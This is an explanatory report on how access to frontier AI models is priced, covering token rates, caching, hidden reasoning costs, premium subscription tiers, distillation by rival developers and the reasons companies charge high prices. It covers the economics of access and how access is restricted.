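# High prices and premium subscriptions as limits on access to the strongest AI models

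## How access to AI models is sold, and what distillation is

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge their highest prices for their strongest models. Where these companies operate, a student or a small business can usually sign up for such a model without anyone's permission, so whether and how much they use it depends on what they can afford. A price gate is a limit that works only through what a user must pay. Vetting is a limit based on who the user is, such as an identity check or a list of approved customers.

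Some argue that high prices protect AI models from being copied, as well as bringing in revenue. A rival developer can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. This takes a great many answers, so charging more for each one would make copying more expensive. Whether high prices protect models in this way depends on how companies sell access and what a copier has to buy.

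### Tokens and the metered bill

Companies measure the use of a language model in tokens. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that an English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so a 750-word article comes to roughly 1,000 tokens. The ratio varies between languages and between models, which can divide the same text differently.

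Software reaches a model through an API, an interface that takes in a request, returns an answer and meters both. The company selling access publishes its rates, called list prices, per million tokens. The input rate covers everything the customer sends, including attached documents and the earlier turns of a conversation. The output rate covers everything the model generates and is typically five times as high. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists rates of $8 for input and $40 for output for the model of that name, the company's most capable generally available model for technical work.

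A third, much lower rate applies to input the company has already processed. A program that works with a model over many steps usually resends the whole conversation at each step, and the customer would otherwise pay full price for the same text every time. With caching, the company stores the processed text for a while and charges the lower rate when it is reused. On Fable 5.2, cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the ordinary rate. Storing the text initially costs somewhat more than sending it normally.

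A small bill makes the proportions clear. One of the examples in Anthropic's *Pricing* is an hour-long coding session that sends 50,000 tokens to the model and gets 15,000 back. At Fable 5.2's rates, and leaving aside a few cents for running time, the session costs:

| | No caching | 40,000 input tokens read from the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input at $8 per million | 50,000 tokens: $0.40 | 10,000 tokens: $0.08 |
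| Cached input at $0.20 per million | none | 40,000 tokens: $0.008 |
| Output at $40 per million | 15,000 tokens: $0.60 | 15,000 tokens: $0.60 |
| Total | $1.00 | about $0.69 |

Output makes up 60% of the first bill and 87% of the second. Caching therefore saves the most money on long documents and long conversations, and saves little for a customer who sends short questions and wants long answers.

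Many heavy users pay less than the list price. Anthropic halves both rates for requests that can wait for processing in batches, and it negotiates volume discounts case by case. The effective price is what a user pays per token after discounts and other arrangements.

### Why a short answer can cost a lot

The strongest models now on sale are reasoning models. Before answering, they generate intermediate text in which they break the problem down, try approaches and check results. Customers pay for this text at the output rate, usually without seeing it.

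A sample request in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* has 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are hidden reasoning. The customer sees only the other 162, or around 120 words. At $40 per million output tokens, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the output would cost 4.7 cents, while the visible words alone would cost about two-thirds of a cent. The amount of reasoning ranges from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. At the same rate, 30,000 reasoning tokens would cost $1.20, even if the answer were a single number. Reasoning can also use up the customer's length limit before any answer appears, and the customer still pays.

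Customers can usually raise or lower the amount of reasoning with an effort setting. Some models, including Fable 5.2, don't let customers turn reasoning off, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning through the API. At most, the customer gets a summary written by a different model, and Anthropic still bills for every token of the original. Compute-heavy modes are settings that use even more compute by having the model reason for longer or make several attempts at a problem.

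List prices are therefore a poor guide to what a task will cost. A model with a lower rate can cost more to use if it generates more reasoning, so OpenAI advises customers to compare models on representative tasks.

### Flat monthly plans

Individuals who use a chatbot or a coding tool often pay a fixed monthly fee instead. The fee buys an allowance, a set amount of use that refills on a schedule. When the allowance runs out, the plan stops or charges extra. Anthropic's *What is the Pro plan?* describes a $20 monthly fee with one limit for each five-hour period and another for each week. Pro subscribers pay separately for API use, by the token.

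Subscribers can't easily tell in advance how much work an allowance will cover. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* estimates that a subscriber to the company's Plus plan can send between 5 and 45 messages in five hours. The range is wide because one message might be a quick question and the next might start an hour of work on a large program. A subscriber who reaches the limit can wait for the reset or switch to another model. Both companies also sell credits for some kinds of further use, so the subscriber again pays according to use.

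Premium tiers are subscriptions that cost about $100 a month or more and give larger allowances or stronger settings. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists three, the most expensive at $500 a month, and Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* describes a $100 plan with five times the usage of its Pro plan. Subscriptions at this level have begun to include metered access, as Anthropic now offers Max subscribers $100 a month in API credits.

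Under a flat plan, the effective price per token depends on how much the subscriber uses. A subscriber who pays $100 for a month and does work that would have cost $400 at API list prices is paying a quarter of the list price. A subscriber who opens the program only twice that month pays far more per token than an API customer would. A heavily used flat plan is thus a cheap source of tokens, and it would be a cheap source for other people too if the subscriber could pass them on. OpenAI forbids Pro subscribers to share their login details, resell access or extract data automatically. Intermediaries known as resellers nevertheless sell access to models, often without the developer's permission.

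### Distillation, step by step

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses rivals of misusing the method, acknowledges that leading developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The student is not always weaker than its teacher. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of that lead to good internal distillation from Opus.

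The developer first chooses prompts, the questions or tasks it will give the teacher. These have to match the ability it wants the student to gain, so a developer that wants a better coding model needs programming tasks. Good prompts are expensive to produce in bulk. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the number of distinct prompts and the number of requests to the teacher as separate budgets. A developer that is short of prompts can give the teacher the same one several times and keep the best reply.

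The developer then collects the teacher's answers and removes the wrong and repetitive ones. Lambert describes much of this work as benign processing, in which a developer uses many tokens from a strong model to refine existing data into a few good training tokens. A developer can therefore buy many more tokens than it trains on.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The student at this point is a model that has already learned from a large body of general text. Given a prompt and the first part of the teacher's answer, it assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Training adjusts the student's internal numbers so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more probable. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training tries to make this sum as small as possible:

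−Σₜ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *q* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The sum would reach zero only if the student predicted every token with certainty. Over many thousands of answers, the student learns to solve similar problems in a way similar to the teacher's. But the results are unpredictable, and according to Lambert, researchers have seen many cases where a particular teacher's outputs made the student worse.

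Libon and colleagues note that a teacher model's visible reasoning is especially useful training material because it shows the student how to break a problem down as well as what to answer. A developer that distils a model with hidden reasoning pays for all of the reasoning text but receives at most a summary of it.

Strong models then go through reinforcement learning. The student attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer can be a set of software tests, a known correct answer or another model that grades against a list of criteria. The teacher can do less at this stage because the student has to generate the attempts, which Interconnects estimates takes most of the computing used in reinforcement learning. A developer cannot buy that part from a rival's API, but it can use the rival's model to write tasks or grade attempts.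 Anthropic reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used Claude for such grading. Because the requests were spread so widely across accounts, Lambert doubted that the grades fed a live training run.

### The older meaning of the word

The term comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, and there it meant something narrower. Their student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to all the possible outputs. Suppose a teacher is completing the sentence "At dusk the sky turned" and gives "orange" 40%, "red" 30%, "pink" 20% and "square" practically nothing. A student that trains on the finished text sees only "orange". A student that trains on the probabilities also learns that "red" would have been nearly as good and that "square" would have been absurd. In symbols, with *p* for the teacher's probabilities and *v* running over every token in the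 vocabulary, the quantity to make small at each step is:

−Σᵥ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*)

API customers do not normally get the numbers that this requires. Many providers used to return some of them, but Libon and colleagues recount that providers restricted the feature because it helped outsiders extract information about the models. Lambert therefore thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for what people now call distillation. Text shows only one of the teacher's choices at each step, so a copier who has only the text will probably need more of it to learn the same thing, and has to buy it at the output rate.

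### The ban on training competitors

AI companies object to distillers, organisations that train their models on another company's outputs without permission. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* prohibit customers from using the service to build a competing product, which expressly includes training competing AI models. OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid using output to develop models that compete with the company's own, and the OpenAI services agreement has the same ban, subject to a "Permitted Exception".

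For years the ban had little visible effect. Lambert recalls that academics and builders of open models in the United States worried about it in 2022 and 2023, but that the worry faded during 2024. By early 2026 no company had acted against a smaller developer. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's outputs in more than 16 million exchanges and training on them. It complained that distillation gives a competitor powerful abilities at a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. It also argued that the resulting models were unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop bioweapons or mount cyberattacks.

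Terms of use do little to stop a distiller that is willing to break them. But the distiller still needs tokens from the teacher model, and somebody has to pay for them, so a high enough price might work where the terms fail. Whether it does depends on how many tokens the student model needs and what the distiller actually pays for each one. High prices also affect people who don't intend to copy anything, including students, researchers and small firms. We therefore need to know both whether high prices stop distillers and which other users they keep out.

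## Three ways a price limits access

A limit on access is a price gate if a stranger who offered enough money would be given access. If the seller would still refuse, something other than price is limiting access, such as vetting, a law or a shortage of computing power.

Companies charge more for stronger models, longer use, more reasoning and faster answers, so the same person can afford one kind of use and not another. A student with $5 can ask the strongest model on general sale a few dozen questions, but can't pay for it to work on a large program for a week.

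Price gates take three forms: rates per token, monthly plans, and compute-heavy modes that come only with expensive plans.

### Rates per token

The table gives standard list prices, in US dollars per million tokens, for some of the strongest models that OpenAI and Anthropic have sold.

| Date of price | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 | $60 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | $75 | $150 |
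| March 2025 | o1-pro | $150 | $600 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | $15 | $120 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (selected organisations only) | $25 | $125 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 |
| By September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |

Prices peaked with o1-pro, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 that uses more computation for each answer. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists o1 itself at $60 per million output tokens, a tenth of the o1-pro price.

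Anthropic set its highest rates for Mythos Preview. According to the company's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the model is available only to participants in a project to find and fix security holes in important software. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then introduced Fable 5 as a model of the same class that the company had made safe for general use, at less than half the price. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the rate stayed the same for Fable 5.1 in September. On 9 November Anthropic cut it by a fifth for Fable 5.2, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI made the same cut eight days later.

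The highest output price for a model on general sale fell from $600 to $40 in 20 months, although the later models are much stronger. The cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster, by a factor of about 13 a year according to Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026).

Prices have also risen at times. Willison records that Google launched two of its Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, at $2 for input and $10 for output, and scheduled both rates to double on 1 December 2026. Under its rate card for large companies, OpenAI charges twice the usual input rate and 1.5 times the usual output rate for many requests above 272,000 input tokens.

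The price gap between the best and the cheapest models remains wide. Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much per token as Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest current model, which costs $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output on short requests. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of model prices, found that earlier reasoning models cost 10 to 80 times as much as models that didn't reason, and warned that advanced reasoning would remain mainly with well-funded organisations. But the same study found that reasoning models went from 83 times the price of the alternatives to about half within two quarters, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap reasoning model.

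A token rate has no entry fee, so it mainly limits how much people can use a model. At $40 per million output tokens, $5 buys 125,000 output tokens of Fable 5.2, so the rate shuts few people out entirely. Gizmodo's *How Much Does It (Really) Cost to Use Claude Fable* calculates the bill for 10 million input and 5 million output tokens, which someone who gives the model long programming jobs might use. The bill was $350 at Fable 5's rates and would be $280 at Fable 5.2's.

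### Monthly plans

With a subscription, by contrast, customers pay a whole month's fee before asking their first question. This shuts out people who need the best model only occasionally as well as people with little money.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pro in December 2024 at $200 a month. The plan gave unlimited use of o1, then the company's strongest model, and added o1 pro mode, which used more computing power for each answer. OpenAI also gave free subscriptions to ten medical researchers it had chosen.

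Rivals followed with plans from $100 to $300. Google's AI Ultra cost $249.99 at its launch in May 2025, and SuperGrok Heavy, from Elon Musk's xAI, cost $300 when it came out that July. Anthropic sold two versions of its Max plan, at $100 and $200.

OpenAI later added a $100 plan below ChatGPT Pro and a $500 plan above it. The $500 plan arrived on 29 September 2026, along with a cut to the $200 plan. New $200 subscriptions would have about half the previous allowance, although OpenAI expected cheaper models and the removal of a five-hour limit to make up for it (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*). Existing subscribers would move to the smaller allowance from 30 October (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*). Heavy users who wanted the old allowance would then have had to consider the $500 plan.

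Subscribers complained, and OpenAI dropped the cut on 29 October. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*, quotes the company's announcement that it was doubling limits on all three plans. According to OpenAI's help page, the company doubled the $100 and $500 plans' allowance for Codex, its coding tool, and Work, its tool for longer office tasks. But on the $200 plan it doubled only the reduced allowance, so a subscriber who still had the old one gained nothing. OpenAI doesn't publish the allowances as numbers.

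In late 2026 the main premium tiers were:

| Plan | Monthly fee | What the fee buys |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Pro 100 | $100 | Pro models and a larger allowance for Work and Codex |
| ChatGPT Pro 200 | $200 | More use than Pro 100; the high-speed Ultrafast mode for one model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in Codex only |
| ChatGPT Pro 500 | $500 | The largest allowance; Ultrafast for GPT-6 Astra as well |
| Claude Max | $100 or $200 | 5 or 20 times the use of the $20 Pro plan |
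| X Super | $100 | 15 times the use of the $8 X plan |
| X Ultra | $200 | 50 times the use of the $8 X plan |

The two X plans cover the Grok models and come from SpaceXSI, which now develops them. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) gives every tier's use as a multiple of the cheapest paid plan. The amount of use included in the $8 plan costs $7.50 on the $30 plan, $6.67 on the $100 plan and $4 on the $200 plan. Someone who can afford $200 a month, and uses it all, pays half as much for each answer as someone who can afford $8.

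Some plans also restrict which models a subscriber can use. According to Willison, Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 through the API and to subscribers on its $100 plan. Gizmodo reported that from 23 June Anthropic planned to bill all use of Fable 5 by the token, whatever plan the customer had, until it had enough capacity to put the model back into its allowances. Even a $200 subscription would then have included no use of Anthropic's best public model. Anthropic now includes Fable 5.2 in its paid plans, starting with the $20 one.

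Anthropic began giving its subscribers API credits in October 2026, and OpenAI copied the offer the same month. At both companies, a subscriber who pays $100, $200 or $500 a month gets that amount back in credits, which expire if unused. The credits can offset the whole fee for a subscriber who needs the API anyway. Willison, who subscribes to both, said he might use his to run public demonstrations.

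### Compute-heavy modes

When o1 pro mode launched, customers couldn't pay for single answers and had to buy a $200 subscription. OpenAI presented reliability as the mode's main strength, and counted a question as solved only if the model answered it correctly in all four attempts. If a model has probability *p* of answering correctly and its attempts are independent, it passes this test with probability *p*⁴. A model that is right 80% of the time passes 41% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time passes 81%. Extra computing that raises single-answer accuracy from 80% to 95% therefore roughly doubles the number of questions on which a user can rely on the model.

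Google and xAI sold similar modes in 2025. Google's $249.99 plan included Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of thought in parallel. xAI's $300 plan included Grok 4 Heavy, which has several copies of the model work on a problem and compare results.

OpenAI has since moved most of this extra thinking to ordinary token billing. Its enterprise rate card lists the same price per token at every reasoning level, from light to ultra. GPT-6 Pro, the successor to the old pro modes, is billed at GPT-6 Astra's standard rates of $10 and $50. A company on this kind of contract can buy a single answer that takes a lot of reasoning and pay only for the tokens.

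The bill still rises quickly with the effort setting. Willison tests each new model by having it draw a pelican riding a bicycle. On GPT-6.2 Astra, the drawing cost 11.6 cents at high effort, 17.7 cents at extra-high and 88.7 cents at maximum. At high effort, this was less than the 18.4 cents it cost on the older GPT-6 Astra. At maximum effort, the newer model cost about 40% more than the older one despite its 20% lower rates, evidently because it used many more tokens. This is only one drawing, but it shows that the effort setting can affect the bill more than the rate does.

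Companies now reserve speed, more than depth, for their expensive plans. Ultrafast mode on GPT-6 Astra requires the $500 plan, and OpenAI says buying credits won't unlock it on a cheaper one. It also uses up the plan's allowance at eight times the normal rate. Large companies can pay for it by the token at $60 for input and $300 for output, six times the standard price. Anthropic's API offers a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast, at double the normal rates. The $100 and $200 tiers of the X plans list the same features and differ only in how much use they allow.

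The number of GPT-6 Pro messages a ChatGPT subscriber can send each week still depends on their plan, so depth of access isn't measured only in tokens.

### What one task costs

Whether a price keeps people out depends on the total cost of the work they want done, and the list price is only one part of that cost. This is clearest in long tasks. Suppose an agent, a program in which a model works through many steps on its own, takes 50 steps to fix a fault in a large program. It starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each step it writes 1,000 tokens, including reasoning, and reads 4,000 tokens of new material such as files and test results. The conversation therefore grows by 5,000 tokens a step and reaches 265,000 tokens by the start of the last step.

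The agent resends the whole conversation at every step. With a starting length *S*, growth of *a* tokens a step and *N* steps, the total input is:

*N* × *S* + *a* × *N*(*N* − 1)/2

Here that comes to 7.1 million tokens, of which the company can bill all but 265,000 at the cached rate. The bill on four models, assuming each one takes the same steps, would be:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
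|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.86 million cached input tokens | $6.86 | $2.74 | $1.37 | $0.69 |
| 265,000 new input tokens | $2.65 | $2.12 | $2.12 | $0.53 |
| 50,000 output tokens | $2.50 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| Total | $12.01 | $6.86 | $5.49 | $1.72 |

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same input and output rates, but the task costs 25% more on Astra because OpenAI charges twice as much for cached input. The real gap would be somewhat smaller because Anthropic also charges for storing the text. OpenAI's 20% price cut between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra lowers this bill by 43%, because the cached rate fell from $1 to $0.40. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) estimated that typical workloads would cost 25% less than on Fable 5, although the input and output rates hadn't changed. The second term in the formula grows with the square of the number of steps,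 so an agent that needs 100 steps reads nearly four times as much cached text as one that needs 50.

In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, cached text made up 80% to 99% of the input. Storing text accounted for 74% of the cost of running Fable 5.1, and the headline rates don't include that charge.

Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same work, so a model with a lower list price can cost more to use. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, measured how often this happens. It compared the list prices of eight reasoning models (input rate plus output rate) with what they actually cost on the same sets of tasks. In the first version, with nine kinds of task, the model with the lower list price cost more in 21.8% of 252 comparisons. In a revised version with 12 kinds of task, it cost more in 32%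 of 336.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but running the full set of tasks on it cost 22% more, mostly because of hidden reasoning. On one problem about lottery odds, both models found the right answer in a similar way, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749, which made its answer two and a half times as expensive. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the bills without reasoning tokens, 70% of the cases where the model with the lower list price cost more disappeared. They also found that the same model could use almost ten times as much reasoning on one run of a question as on another, so a user can't know the cost of a single answer in advance.

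List prices predict actual cost better when the gap between them is large. They ranked the models correctly in about two-thirds of the Stanford comparisons, and in *Science Prediction Universe* differences in price explained most of the spread in cost between agents. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol read slightly more text per run than GPT-6 Astra at its maximum setting but cost a fifth as much. Models with the same list price can still differ widely in cost. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were both priced at $10 for input and $50 for output, but running a set of benchmarks at maximum effort cost $5,324 on Astra and $13,129 on Fable 5.1, according to figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis that Willison reproduces.

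Comparisons of cost per task should also account for how often each model succeeds, which the Stanford study left out. In *The Price of Thinking* (2026), the economist Yeabin Moon tested several models on 30 problems from a school mathematics competition. Fable 5 solved all 30 at an average of 21.6 cents per problem, and OpenAI's mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 at 2.3 cents per problem. The whole set cost $6.47 on Fable 5 and $0.70 on Terra, so each of the two extra correct answers cost about $2.89. With only 30 problems, the difference of two correct answers could be luck. Fable 5's costs also varied widely, with half its answers costing about 10 cents or less and the most expensive costing $1.99.

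A buyer who only needs most problems solved would choose the cheaper model, so the high price of Fable 5 would not keep them from doing the job. The price matters to people who have problems only the stronger model can solve, or whose mistakes are expensive.

### Cases that test the definition

Access to Claude Mythos 5 is limited by vetting rather than price. It has the same underlying model and price as Fable 5, but Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards that keep Fable from helping with dangerous work, and offered Mythos only to organisations it had vetted. A wealthy company that fails the check can't buy it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same arrangement for the current version.

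Vetting also limits access to some abilities of the model on general sale. Anthropic passes many biology and cybersecurity questions from Fable 5.2 to weaker models, and customers with legitimate work in those fields have to apply for looser safeguards. Any customer can therefore buy access to Fable 5.2's programming ability, but access to its full ability in biology also requires approval.

Some models are both expensive and restricted to approved customers. The highest standard output rate for a text model on OpenAI's enterprise rate card is $75 per million tokens. It applies to two models, one aimed at cybersecurity and the other at life sciences, and both require approval. Mythos Preview also had a high price and was available only to selected organisations, but Anthropic set aside $100 million in usage credits for them, which covered much or all of the price.

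A $20 plan with a small allowance of the strongest model is a price gate on the amount of use. A subscriber who uses up the allowance can buy credits or move to a larger plan without any check on who they are. It would still be a price gate if the company sold no credits, because the subscriber could pay for the next plan up.

A regional ban is not a price limit, because rich and poor customers in the excluded country are equally unable to buy. Governments can impose such limits too. Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 because of US export controls, and restored it to a set of American organisations after the government approved. A ban can still lead to a price limit if resellers offer the model in the excluded country, since buyers there must then pay the resellers' price.

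The hardest case to classify is a product that is temporarily not for sale. On 10 September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for GPT-6 Astra was so high, and Keverenge reports that the pause lasted nearly three weeks. Existing subscribers kept their plan, but new customers could buy nothing above the $100 plan. OpenAI was rationing a limited supply by who had signed up first, which is neither a price gate nor vetting. If it had instead raised the price until enough people gave up, the same shortage would have produced a price gate.

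## Why the strongest models cost so much

A company might charge a high price because the model is expensive to run, because the company has too few chips to serve everyone, because some customers will pay far more than others, or because it wants to make copying the model expensive. Several of these reasons can apply at once, and AI companies don't publish the figures that would let outsiders separate them. Better chips would lower a price based on running costs, but a company that wanted to deter copiers would have reason to keep charging a lot even after the model became cheap to run.

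### The cost of running a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. To produce each token, chips read parameters from memory and calculate with them. Many of the largest models use only some of their parameters for any one token, but the company running the model still has to keep all of them in the memory of expensive chips. The chips produce an answer one token at a time, so a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before replying repeats this process 10,000 times. The chips can process the tokens of a prompt together, which is one reason companies charge less for input than for output.

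The effects of model size and reasoning on cost multiply, as some invented figures show. Suppose a group of chips costs $24 an hour and produces 2,000 tokens a second across all customers. That makes 7.2 million tokens an hour, at $3.33 per million. A larger model that needs twice as many chips and produces tokens at half the speed costs $13.33 per million. If longer reasoning also makes it use five times as many tokens per answer, each answer costs 20 times as much to produce.

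Speed also adds to the cost. Chips produce the most tokens per hour when they handle many customers' requests together, but each customer then waits longer. A fast mode gives each customer a bigger share of the chips, so the chips produce fewer tokens per hour.

Companies have most directly attributed high prices to the cost of running the models. When OpenAI launched its $200 plan in 2024, it said that more advanced AI takes "significantly more compute". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called GPT-4.5 "a giant, expensive model" in a post that TechPowerUp reproduced. Its input price was 30 times that of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's standard model. Size also raises costs for cheaper rivals. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it expensive to run even though Moonshot planned to let anyone download it, according to Big Technology's *AI Model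 Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*.

But prices have moved in ways that running costs can't easily explain. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the prices of two of its top models by up to 80%. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic dropped a planned 50% price increase for its mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet 5, without giving a reason, according to The Stack's *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts*. Sonnet 5 would have cost the same to run at either price. Anthropic made an operating profit on revenue of $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Pricing Innovation's *What do Anthropic's recent pricing moves imply for the long-term pricing*. On average, then, its customers paid more than its models cost to run.

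### Too few chips

An AI company can't add chips quickly. If customers want more answers than its chips can produce, it can raise the price, cap each customer's use or turn new customers away.

OpenAI had meant to release GPT-4.5 to its $20 and $200 subscribers on the same day in February 2025. But Sam Altman announced that the company was "out of GPUs", the chips that run the models, and needed tens of thousands more. Slashdot's *OpenAI Sam Altman Says the Company Is 'Out of GPUs'* quotes TechCrunch's report that subscribers to the $200 plan would get the model first and those on the $20 plan a week later.

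OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, but demand kept pace. In September, OpenAI paused sales of its $200 plan. Its head of product, Thibault Sottiaux, said that this plan put the most strain on its systems and that the pause was the smallest step that would keep access as broad as possible (Osmonbekov 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*). OpenAI had also paused sales of its $20 plan in November 2023. Subscribers on a fixed fee pay no more for using more, so a large flat-rate plan is an obvious one to stop selling in a shortage. The journalist Reed Albergotti also linked the new plans that followed at the end of September to a shortage, in *OpenAI's new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck* (2026).

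Anthropic's handling of Fable 5 is a clear case of a company using price to ration a model. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported that paid plans would include the model for two weeks after its launch on 9 June. Anthropic then planned to charge for it by the token until it had enough computing capacity. Noqta (2026) reports that the company moved the end of the included period to 7 July and explained that demand for Fable 5 exceeded the computing available.

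The included use ended on 19 July, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, but by then the company had decided not to remove Fable 5 from its more expensive plans. From 20 July, Max subscribers, who pay $100 a month or more, could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it. Subscribers on the $20 Pro plan got a one-time credit of $100 and then had to pay by the token. The same rules now apply to Fable 5.2, so the removal that Anthropic had called temporary has lasted for Pro subscribers. They can use the model, but their allowance doesn't cover it except during temporary launch offers.

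Anthropic said in July that demand for Fable had been hard to manage and that it was still investing in capacity. Observers attributed the change to competition. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* pointed to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model with similar performance at a third of the cost. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, asked why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model. He also wondered whether the company would have to take chips away from training new models to serve its subscribers. If so, the shortage was partly Anthropic's choice, since it decides how to divide its chips between training and customers.

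Pricing Innovation concluded from the Fable 5 launch that Anthropic was using price to manage demand, and predicted that heavy users would face rising unit prices for several years. It expected AI companies to charge as electricity suppliers do, with caps on use and discounts at quiet times. The caps and discounts exist, but Anthropic has since cut Fable's rates, and the largest subscriptions still offer the cheapest use. OpenAI has also planned to add about 26 gigawatts of chips, with deliveries beginning in late 2026. If a chip shortage is the main reason prices are high, they should fall as those chips arrive.

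### Charging more to people who will pay more

Companies would have a reason to sell expensive plans even if chips were plentiful. A lawyer may get a hundred times as much value from a model as a hobbyist does, but the company can't tell how much each would pay, so it can sell a limited version cheaply and a full version at a high price, and let customers choose. The economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian described this practice in the late 1990s under the name versioning. It is a form of price discrimination, the practice of charging customers different prices for reasons other than cost.

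Suppose a company has two customers. A student would pay up to $40 a month for a limited version of a model and $50 for the full version. A professional would pay up to $60 for the limited version and $520 for the full one. Leaving running costs aside, the company could do the following:

| What the company sells | Student pays | Professional pays | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version at $50 | $50 | $50 | $100 |
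| Full version at $520 | nothing | $520 | $520 |
| Limited version at $40, full version at $500 | $40 | $500 | $540 |

The last offer earns the most. The company can't charge $520 for the full version while selling the limited one for $40, because the professional would be $20 better off buying the limited one. At $500, the two versions are equally good deals for the professional.

The student would have paid $50 for the full version. The company would not sell it at that price, even if it cost only $15 a month to provide, because the professional would then pay only $50 too. The company would also avoid improving the limited version much. If the professional came to value that version at $200, buying it for $40 would leave them $160 better off, so the company could charge at most $360 for the full version. Versioning therefore gives a company a reason to hold back features it could afford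 to give everyone.

OpenAI's $500 plan fits this pattern well. When the plan launched, only its subscribers could use Ultrafast mode. If cost were the only obstacle, OpenAI could have sold credits for the mode to subscribers on cheaper plans, at a rate that covered the cost. A shortage of fast capacity might explain the restriction, but a high rate for credits would have dealt with that too. On launch day, OpenAI also announced a cut to the $200 plan's allowance, which gave heavy users another reason to upgrade, although the company attributed the cut to more efficient models.

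Anthropic gives priority at busy times to Max subscribers but not to Pro subscribers. This rations chips in a shortage, and it also makes the cheaper plan worse, especially for people who work with the model all day. In April 2025 the company explained the Max plan by saying that its most active users' top request was more access, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Debuts $200-per-Month Subscription to Claude AI Model*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Offers $200 Monthly Chatbot Subscription* (2025) described Anthropic as the latest AI company to test how much it could charge consumers. Both accounts can be true, since the people who most want extra access are usually the ones who will pay for it.

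Even $500 a month is a small sum for some buyers. The analyst Kashyap Kompella said in TechTarget's *OpenAI targets knowledge workers with pricy ChatGPT Pro* that a $200-a-month plan, or $2,400 a year, would pay off if it made a worker earning $200,000 more productive. To cover its price, the plan would have to save about 1.2% of that worker's time, or 24 hours in a 2,000-hour year. The $500 plan would have to save 60 hours.

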